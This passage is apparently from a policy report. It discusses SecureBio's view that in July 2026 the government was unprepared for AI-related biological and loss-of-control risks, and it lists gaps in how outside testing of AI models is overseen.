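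SecureBio argues that the government was not well prepared even for biological risks, as would be expected if biology had crowded out preparation for loss of control. Companies still decide which outside testers to admit and what those testers may examine, no rule requires them to act on the findings, and officials have not settled what result would count as dangerous. SecureBio is paid to test models and would gain from the changes it recommends, but the gaps it lists are matters of public record. These gaps suggest that the government was unready in July 2026 mainly because it had built so little for any of these dangers, not because it had prepared for the wrong one.
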